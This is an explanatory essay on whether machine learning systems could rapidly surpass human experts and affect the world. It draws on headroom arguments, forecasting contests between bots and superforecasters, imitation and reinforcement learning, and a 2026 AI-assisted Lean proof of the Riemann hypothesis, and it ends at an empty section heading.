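# Could machine learning systems rapidly surpass human experts, and how could they act on the world?

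## The argument and its terms

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer learns to do a task from examples or practice, instead of following rules written by a programmer. It has produced programs that play board games, predict the shapes of proteins, translate, write software and hold conversations, and at a few of these tasks they outperform every human. Since the 1960s researchers have argued about what would happen if machines outperformed humans across the whole range of intellectual work. One much-debated answer is that a generally capable system could go from the level of a good professional to far beyond it in a short time. On this view, the system would also not need a body to affect the world, because people could carry out its ideas and designs, and robots could do some of the rest.

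### Four premises and a conclusion

Written out step by step, the argument looks like this:

1. In many tasks the best humans are far from the best performance possible.
2. Training can take a system past the people whose work it learned from.
3. The passage from expert level to far beyond it is short.
4. A system's output can become large effects in the world, through people or through machines.

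Conclusion: generally capable machine learning systems could rapidly surpass human experts and then change the world on a large scale, with or without bodies.

Premise 1 is that there is headroom, the distance between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. If there is little headroom, a machine can only slightly outperform the best human. Premise 2 counters the objection that a program trained on human work can only imitate it. Premise 3 supports the claim that machines could surpass experts rapidly. Without it, they may still overtake experts, but over decades, while schools, courts and companies adjust. Premise 4 extends the argument to how these systems could affect the world outside the computer.

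Much disagreement comes from different readings of the word "could". On the weakest reading, the conclusion is that nothing in physics, mathematics or the method of training rules such systems out. Premises 1, 2 and 4 support that reading, and a decade of slow progress in AI would not count against it. A stronger reading adds that the change would be rapid, which also requires premise 3 and a stated timescale. AISafety.info, a team of specialists and volunteers who write introductions to the subject, means years rather than centuries, while other writers mean months.

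The strongest reading is that all this is likely. Judging that requires a probability for every premise and for things the premises leave out, such as whether companies keep paying for ever larger systems and whether governments let them. Each uncertain premise lowers the combined probability. Someone who gives each of the four premises 80 per cent, assuming the ones before it, should give them about 41 per cent together. A survey chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) splits the question similarly, into a claim about human-level AI arriving before 2100 and a claim about the step from there to vastly superhuman AI.

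### What a machine learning system is

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To write a paragraph, the computer picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the paragraph is done. At first the parameters are random and the output is gibberish. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the output scores better on some measure. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is called the training compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade.

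Language models begin with imitation learning. Engineers take something a person wrote, hide the next word, compare the model's prediction with the word the person used, and adjust the parameters to make that word more probable. They do this across much of the public internet. Engineers don't teach the model grammar or chemistry as subjects, but training encodes some of both in the parameters because that improves the predictions. By 2020 this method had produced OpenAI's GPT-3, which could translate, answer questions and write plausible samples of news articles, and a little retraining turned it into a chatbot, as If Anyone Builds It's *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* recounts. This training poses a difficulty for premise 2 because its target is whatever people wrote.

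Reinforcement learning instead trains a system to succeed at a task. The system makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the moves in the successful attempts more probable. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, trained on thousands of human games. Its successor AlphaZero started from the rules alone and, according to *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) with less than 24 hours of practice at each. Games are easy to score because their rules determine who wins. Much of mathematics and programming can also be scored automatically, since a program can check whether a proof is valid or whether code passes its tests. Researchers call such a signal a verifiable reward. There is no comparable way to check a foreign policy or a novel.

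An agent is a model run in a loop with tools. Engineers write a surrounding program that treats some of the model's outputs as commands, such as to search for something, run code or send a message. The program executes the command, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, and this can continue for hours or days. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 project that used AI runs to move the 500,000 lines of code in Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. A text predictor's output can therefore take effect without a person retyping it, which is the simplest case of what premise 4 requires.

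### From human level to superintelligence

The argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that greatly outdid even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is work of this kind, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* reprints the passage, including its conclusion that such a machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to control it.

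Good's record as a forecaster is mixed. He expected the first such machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and the leading systems do run on artificial neural networks. But he also thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century. He starts from a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything, so he doesn't explain how training would produce one, and he gives no timescale for what follows. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the same lines and then defines AI's improvement of AI broadly enough to include cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out.

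The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the term "superintelligence", which has replaced "ultraintelligent". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) had already listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these domains.

The words "virtually all" exclude systems that outperform people at only a few tasks. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a page by sceptics, points out that if the definition required only better-than-human performance, it would include pocket calculators, which multiply faster than any accountant, and dogs that sniff out drugs. A chess engine can beat the world champion, but it has no way to accept a request to draft a contract or comfort a child. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo on the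 same ground, along with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, although biologists find its output extremely useful. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community. They do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they perform worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

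Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a competent person. Expert level is the performance of practised professionals in one field. This is a very different standard, since the median adult cannot do tax law or organic chemistry at all. Definitions of AGI vary. Genewein and colleagues set it at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, while AISafety.info requires a system that can do every human job that does not need a body, including tax lawyer and chemist. People who disagree about how long it will take to reach superintelligence may therefore be counting from different starting points.

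Definitions of superintelligence also vary. Genewein and colleagues reserve "artificial superintelligence" for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so perhaps ten times faster. A system that only outperformed every individual specialist would meet Bostrom's definition but not theirs. They hold that nobody can be certain even a system that met their definition would cure ageing or restore the climate.

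Real systems do not climb these rungs evenly. They have uneven ability, which means that one system is far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. Among the AI feats of 2026, Genewein and colleagues list a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, a rate of output no mathematician matches. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Yet Genewein and colleagues judge current models not yet general enough to count as AGI, a bar set at the ability of the median person. Because a system must reach that bar even in its weakest skills, the first one to do so will already be superhuman at many tasks. The argument's conclusion is also more modest than the word "superintelligence" suggests. A system that far surpassed human experts in chemistry, software and persuasion would satisfy it even if it remained poor at comedy.

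Does "general" ability make sense at all? The AI researcher François Chollet, whom AI Myths quote at length, holds that intelligence exists only relative to a specific problem, and that humans are specialised in being human just as an octopus is in being an octopus. AI Myths add that programs are typically useless outside the one task for which people built them. That was a fair description of chess engines and image classifiers, and it does not fit a language model that translates, writes code and answers questions about law. Chollet's deeper point survives, but it does less damage than it seems to, because generality can be a matter of degree. The Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as their formal anchor, rates an agent π by its performance over every computable task μ:

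Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect on the task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate the sum, and Genewein and colleagues do not use it literally. But it shows that a specialist like AlphaGo, which gets nearly all its score from one term, can be measured on the same scale as a generalist without assuming that the two share a common essence.

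*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a human intellect does, only much faster. At a thousand times human speed, a year of round-the-clock thinking takes under nine hours. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing organisation across many general fields. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* follows Bostrom in defining the third form, quality superintelligence, as at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The usual comparison is with other animals, such as chimpanzees, which could not do algebra even if they had more time.

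The form a system takes affects what it can do first. The guide gives the example of looking up a fact online. One person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. Collectives do best on work that splits into parts. Bostrom argues that the forms converge in the end because each could eventually develop the others. That may be right over the long run, but premise 3 is about the short run, when the difference matters.

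### The AISafety.info case for a fast passage

AISafety.info has published a short, widely posted version of the case for premise 3. It gives four reasons why the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might not take long.

The argument starts from the growth of inputs to AI development. Investment, hardware and software efficiency are all growing exponentially, and this should continue because AI that could fully replace human workers would bring returns on the scale of the whole economy. The AISafety.info text on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a worked example: if effective computing power rises tenfold a year, it would take a decade to go from the equivalent of one human to the equivalent of all humans. That rate is defensible. Genewein and colleagues multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for computing per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithmic efficiency, then round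 the result, 11.25, down to ten, warning that every factor is uncertain. How fast ability would grow depends on how it scales with computing power. If each equal step in ability takes ten times the computing power of the step before, tenfold growth produces steady progress of one step a year, but if ability is proportional to computing power, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues say that no definitive answer is available on how ability scales.

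The next argument is that human intelligence may span only a narrow part of the possible range, just as human size is a tiny part of the range of sizes in the universe. If so, an improving machine would pass through the human range quickly. AISafety.info notes that in chess and Go, only years separated programs that matched the best players from programs far stronger than any player. The evidence here is an analogy and two board games with fixed rules, so the argument depends on how wide the human range is in other kinds of work.

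The third reason is that a fresh insight could create a new paradigm and cause a sudden leap in progress, as the Manhattan Project did for bombs. AISafety.info concedes in the Forum text that progress in most areas has been continuous and that this example only illustrates a possibility. The example gives some support to the claim that progress could be fast, but almost none to the claim that fast progress is likely.

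They say the most important reason is that AI will increasingly contribute to AI progress, and they describe two ways this might happen. In the first, proposed by Good, a single system writes smarter versions of itself. In the second, anyone in the economy can create, copy and speed up AI workers of human ability, and the proceeds pay for better ones. The second requires many competent systems, but none of them has to be a genius at machine design.

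Unlike the four premises, these four reasons are alternatives. Premise 3 holds if any one of them is strong enough, so a critic has to answer them all. They overlap, however, since AI that does research is also a growing input, and a shortage of chips would weaken both reasons. AISafety.info writes that nobody knows how long the transition will take, and that even the more gradual scenarios under discussion take years. Its case for premise 1 is in a companion article, *Human-level is not the limit*. The main article gives premise 2 half a sentence, about game-playing programs that no longer benefit from human input. On premise 4, it says only that the effects depend on how people use the technology, and that the technology may not remain a tool.

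## Whether there is much room above the best humans

Premise 1 requires room for improvement above the best humans, and the amount of room varies enormously between tasks. Noughts and crosses has none, because a child can learn never to lose, and no machine can do better than draw against that child. Chess and Go have a great deal, and programs kept improving long after they had beaten the world champions. Before those programs existed, nobody could tell from the champions' games how much better the play could get. Most kinds of work present the same difficulty, because people can't observe the best possible performance, only the best human one.

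A task can also lack headroom because it is too random for anyone to do well. Forecasting a fair coin is an example. A common measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

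The first part comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second part is the forecaster's own error, so it measures how much room there is to improve. For a fair coin, the first part is 0.25. A forecaster who says 50 per cent has no error of their own, so even a superintelligence could not expect to do better.

However, q depends on what the forecaster can observe. Someone who filmed the coin in the air and calculated its spin might call it correctly most of the time. Nobody knows q for an election or a war, so a mediocre score could mean either a poor forecaster or an unpredictable event.

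### The limits of human brains

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, lists several biological limits on intelligence. A baby's head must fit through the birth canal, which restricts brain size. Brains use a lot of energy. Signals travel slowly along neurons, and the ion channels that produce them are unreliable. Adding neurons also helps less and less, because wiring takes up a growing share of the space. These limits are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level that human biology allows.

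Most of these limits don't apply to computers. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so a judgement that takes half a second can involve only about a hundred steps in sequence. The brain compensates by running billions of neurons at once, but some calculations need many steps that each depend on the one before, and a processor can perform billions of such steps a second. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre draws 100 million watts or more.

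These comparisons show that machines can have far more hardware to think with, but that doesn't guarantee better thinking. Sotala points out that adding memory chips to a simulated brain would not enlarge its working memory, the amount a person can hold in mind at once. Working memory may depend on how well the brain separates relevant from irrelevant information, which is closer to a software problem.

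*Superintelligence*, by Bostrom, makes another argument, based on evolution. Human brains have changed little since people built the first cities, which was very recent by evolutionary standards. If a less intelligent ancestor had been able to build a civilisation, it would have done so first. Humans are therefore probably near the minimum intelligence needed to build one, and there is no reason to expect that minimum to be near the maximum possible. Sotala adds that human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet the two species differ vastly in what they can do. But culture explains much of that difference. People learn language, arithmetic and farming from earlier generations, and someone who grew up alone would invent very little of them. The argument makes it plausible that there is a lot of room above human intelligence, but it doesn't show how much.

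Some direct evidence shows no sign that the benefits of extra ability level off near the top of the human range. It comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, cited by Sotala, which has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people over 50 years. About 1 per cent of the general population earn a patent. Among people in the top 1 per cent of ability, 3.8 per cent of the lowest quarter and 7.5 per cent of the highest quarter earned one, as did 19 per cent of a group selected at one in 10,000. Talented children may also get better schooling and useful contacts, so ability may not explain the whole difference.

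### Which parts of expertise could be extended

Sotala divides expertise into pattern recognition and mental simulation. Pattern recognition lets an expert see at once what kind of situation they are in and what usually works. The psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire. The lieutenant felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor then collapsed into a burning basement he had not known about.

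When a situation is unfamiliar, experts mentally simulate what might have caused it and what each action would lead to. Klein found that these simulations tend to involve only about three causes and six steps, and he suspects that working memory sets the limit. A model this small can still be useful. One professor predicted fairly accurately how the Polish economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. The professor did not anticipate that the government would be more cautious about closing unproductive plants than it had said.

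Simulation looks like the easier part to extend. Computer models already handle thousands of variables, so a machine could add the government's caution to the Polish model and check whether the predictions improved. Sotala also suggests that a machine could investigate many possible causes in parallel and combine the results. AI forecasters now do something like this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which a system from the startup FutureSearch estimated the chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three sub-agents and searched 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7 per cent.

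The room for improvement in pattern recognition depends more on the field. Weather forecasters and chess players become good because they quickly find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts often never find out, and in fields with so little feedback, experienced people may be hardly better than beginners. A machine would face the same lack of feedback, but it could learn from far more recorded cases than any person could study. Better theory can also make a field more predictable, as modern meteorology did for weather forecasting, which had been mostly guesswork. If this is right, the room for improvement should be largest where records are plentiful and outcomes are clear.

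### Kelly's objection

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale with room above humans. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), he argues that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and that squirrels can remember the locations of several thousand acorns. He also expects that a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He argues that intelligence must be finite, like every other physical quantity, and asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the maximum.

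Headroom applies to one task at a time, so it can exist without a single scale of intelligence. Kelly accepts that calculators and search engines exceed people in particular abilities. Machines could exceed people in a hundred more without anyone having to combine the results into one number. Fixed resources do force trade-offs, but a larger machine has more resources to divide up. A general system can also use a specialist one, as a language model does when it runs a calculator. A finite limit can still be far above human ability. The speed of light is finite, for instance, but it is over 20 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter. Kelly's argument is still a good reason not to generalise from one task to another. For example, headroom in chess is no evidence of headroom in teaching or diplomacy.

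### Forecasting as a test case

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more narrowly that AI could do little better than trained humans at forecasting, because much uncertainty about the future is irreducible. In the formula above, this would mean that trained forecasters have already made (p − q)² small. If so, even a superintelligence would have trouble planning far ahead, since planning requires predicting what each action will cause.

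Weather shows how such a limit can arise. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow exponentially. If they grew tenfold every five days, measuring everything ten times more precisely would extend useful forecasts by only five days. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, weather forecasts become random at about 15 days. But as Sotala replies, a limit can exist without humans being close to it. Planning can also reduce the need to predict. An engineer who cannot forecast next year's storms can still build a sea wall that withstands them.

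Ordinary forecasters were well short of the limit. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best participants were called superforecasters. On the scale where guessing scores 0.25, they scored about 0.125 in their first year, against 0.185 for the others. Sotala also reports that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away, probably without considering vastly more factors. But superforecasters are human, so testing the claim about trained humans requires comparing them with machines.

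Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has run such tests. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus analyses, reports the results of four contests between a team of the platform's top human forecasters and a team of the best AI entries, or bots. Both teams answered the same questions before anyone knew the outcomes. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

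| Quarter | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The bots lost every time, although the late 2024 result could be due to chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

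Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament. One of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in summer 2025, and another came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Entrants earned the most points by staying closest to the right answer for longest, on questions such as the price of Brent crude oil. Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot took its developer, Jeffrey Liang, less than 150 hours to build and cost a couple of thousand dollars.

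First place does not show the margin of victory. The people who enter are not necessarily the world's best, and the more bots compete, the more likely it is that one gets lucky. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a writer who works with the forecasting startup Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The cup also covers only about four months, so it cannot test forecasts over several years.

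ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, provides a second line of evidence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the top system, from Cassi AI, was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41 per cent of the time. Failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none, and the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with outperformance.

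The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, and the institute adjusts statistically for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time pressure. Humans can also use AI to forecast. In a study of 991 people cited in *AI forecasting in 2026*, an AI assistant made forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. Today's superforecasters with today's tools would probably beat their own 2024 results.

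Some evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and entrants see the current market price before they answer. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 entrants had reliably beaten that price by August 2026. A Cassi system and the superforecaster median came closest. Market prices may already be near the limit of accuracy, or these two may have stayed close to the price they had seen. Trading results suggest that prices do contain exploitable errors. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and with so many traders, the top returns could be due to luck.

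Planning needs conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if someone took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions. But it reports that an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse on conditional ones. The institute's experts think AI has since improved on these questions but still trails the best superforecasters.

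If the AI lead on ordinary questions is real, even a narrow one shows that the best humans have not reached the limit. There is also reason to expect some further improvement, since Telling the Future notes that AI forecasters still cannot open some web pages that people can read. But a narrow lead doesn't show how far the limit is above the best humans, because a steadily improving machine would at first pass them by only a little wherever the limit was.

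Superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, about a third of the error of an uninformed guess. A perfect score is 0, so the most anyone could improve on them is 0.081, and an unknown part of that error is due to chance. Leading AI models were improving by 0.016 a year, according to an October 2025 estimate. At that rate they would reach a perfect score about five years after matching superforecasters, which is impossible if any of the events are truly uncertain. Progress will have to slow before then, and the score at which it slows will be the best available evidence of how much room for improvement there was.

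## How training can take a system past its human teachers

Training can take a model past its human teachers because, in practice, imitation can filter out many of their mistakes, and reinforcement learning doesn't need human examples. A model that imitated people perfectly could at best match them. If the chess games in its training data were full of blunders, it would blunder too.

### Averaging out individual mistakes

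Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If three experts are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 78.4 per cent of the time. With eleven such experts, the figure is 92 per cent. Voting helps only if the experts are right more often than wrong and make different mistakes. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right only 35 per cent of the time. If they all learned the same error from the same textbook, voting won't remove it.

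A language model can be used to take a similar vote, because its probabilities reflect how often different people would make each choice. If 60 per cent of players find the good move in a chess position and the rest split evenly between four blunders, a model that copies these frequencies will blunder 40 per cent of the time. Engineers can change this with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5 the good move's share rises from 60 to 90 per cent, and when T is near zero the model almost always plays it.

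Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models on records of online chess games by players rated up to a chosen limit. At low temperature, the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 played at a level of roughly 1,500. A model trained on players up to 1,300 also surpassed its teachers, but one trained on players up to 1,500 did not. The researchers attribute this failure to the stronger players' games being less diverse, which left fewer differing mistakes to cancel out.

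*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a follow-up by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes two more ways a model can surpass its teachers. When experts know different subjects, a model can learn which one to imitate on each question, and so outperform each of them across all the subjects combined. It can also combine facts when no single expert knew them all. The experiments used simulated experts and artificial data, so they show that these effects are possible but not how much they contribute to commercial models.

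Averaging human players' choices still can't produce a good move that almost none of them would make. In its second game against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a 37th move that astonished professional commentators and helped it win. AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000, so a vote among human players would have rejected it.

### Learning from results

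AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), learned without any human games. It has a neural network that takes in a board position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate v of who will win. The network starts with random parameters, and training repeats the following loop:

1. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations, guided by the network. It runs 1,600 of these simulations and concentrates on the moves that look best.
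2. It chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one. These visit counts give a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's own set, p.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends. The rules determine the result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z. Leaving out a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, it minimises (z − v)² − Σ π log p.

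AlphaGo Zero's search looks ahead, so it chooses better moves than the program's neural network does alone. Training the network to copy the search improves the network's own choices, which makes the next search better. Because the program plays itself, its opponent improves at the same rate. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

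DeepMind also trained a similar network on the moves of human experts. It predicted those experts' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network played better and was beating it within 24 hours of training.

Language models can learn from results in a similar way on problems with verifiable rewards. In a widely used method that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published in 2024, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

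advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two succeed and earn 1 and six fail and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training adjusts the parameters to make the pieces of text in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable, in proportion to these numbers. Rarer successes count for more, so if only one of the eight attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65.

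This is a crude way to assign credit, because every step in a successful attempt gets the same score, even the useless ones. The method relies on useful steps appearing more often in successes than in failures over many problems. The model also learns nothing when all eight attempts fail, since they all have the same reward and every advantage is zero. Imitation learning is therefore still important, because it makes the model good enough to succeed occasionally.

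DeepSeek used this approach to train R1-Zero without giving it any worked solutions during reinforcement learning. The model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Taking the most common of the trained model's many answers to each question corrected some of its remaining errors and raised the rate to 86.7 per cent.

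### Searching with a checker

A system can also do better than its usual standard by making many attempts and keeping the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent in 100 tries and over 99 per cent in 500. But someone or something has to recognise the success. A majority vote would be useless, because the right answer would be in a tiny minority.

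Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search. The final program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, was rated 3,055. A 400-point lead on this scale means an expected score of about 91 per cent. In mathematics, where there is no opponent, proof checkers play a similar role to the rules of Go, and in 2026 they made it possible to trust a result that no person had read in full.

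### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25 per cent of the numbers up to 100, but only about 7.8 per cent of those up to a million. A standard formula estimates the number of primes below any number x, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than √x. At a million, the formula is off by about 130, while √x is 1,000. Formally, the hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers. It states that every zero with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly ½.

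On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had made with Claude, the company's AI model. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, on the basis of four checks:

1. **The statement is right.** The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording.
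2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put Mathlib's version of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checking programs accepted the exported proof, including Lean's own and others that third parties had written in different programming languages.

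Lean can check a language model's proofs independently because its kernel, the part that checks proofs, is a small program that applies fixed logical rules and is not itself a language model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another version written in a different programming language. Two of these proof checkers also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

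Individual mathematicians also ran their own checks of the proof, which the field had sought for 167 years. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reached the same result and recorded that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

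*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge describes the collaboration. Mathematicians long ago proved an analogue of the hypothesis for function fields, which involve polynomials instead of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, depends on multiplicity, the number of times a root repeats. Differentiating a polynomial can reveal its repeated roots, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

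Alpöge's example is a step involving theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. A chain of them could be used in place of multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts. Alpöge expected this idea to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he says there were tens of such moments. His timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November with the generalised hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions. Claude was therefore building on very recent work as well as on Alpöge's direction.

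Nobody outside Anthropic can say exactly how much Alpöge and Claude each contributed. Alpöge has not disclosed his prompts or how much computing power he used, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that current AI could not have done it alone, and that AGI would not have needed a human guide.

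Marcus is right that this was a collaboration, but nobody has tested whether Claude could have succeeded with less help. An earlier result suggests that it needs less expert help on some problems. In August, Claude proved a result about the zeta function while trying and failing to prove the hypothesis itself. The paper lists Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, while Alpöge and another mathematician studied the result afterwards and took responsibility for communicating it. Anthropic reports that Claude recommended having a human number theorist validate the findings. However, this account of who did what comes from the company that sells Claude, and the August result was much less important than the later one.

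Premise 2 requires Claude to have gone beyond the people it learned from, but not to have worked alone. If Alpöge's account is accurate, Claude contributed ideas that had not occurred to him, even though he is an expert and had wanted to solve this problem since childhood. That is strong evidence for the premise in mathematics. It would be stronger if outsiders could see which ideas came from Claude.

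When AI solves a famous problem, the problem may be one that happened to suit machines. This selection effect is less of a worry with the Riemann hypothesis than with earlier results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, points out in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that people had named the hypothesis in advance as the test to watch.

A human may also have been close. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo released an incomplete 940-page draft that takes a completely different approach. He wrote it without AI over almost 12 years. Brian Conrad, his former doctoral adviser, called it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo says it is not fit to submit. If he completes it, that will show that the hypothesis was within human reach and that the machine's advantage was mainly speed.

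### What remains open about the proof

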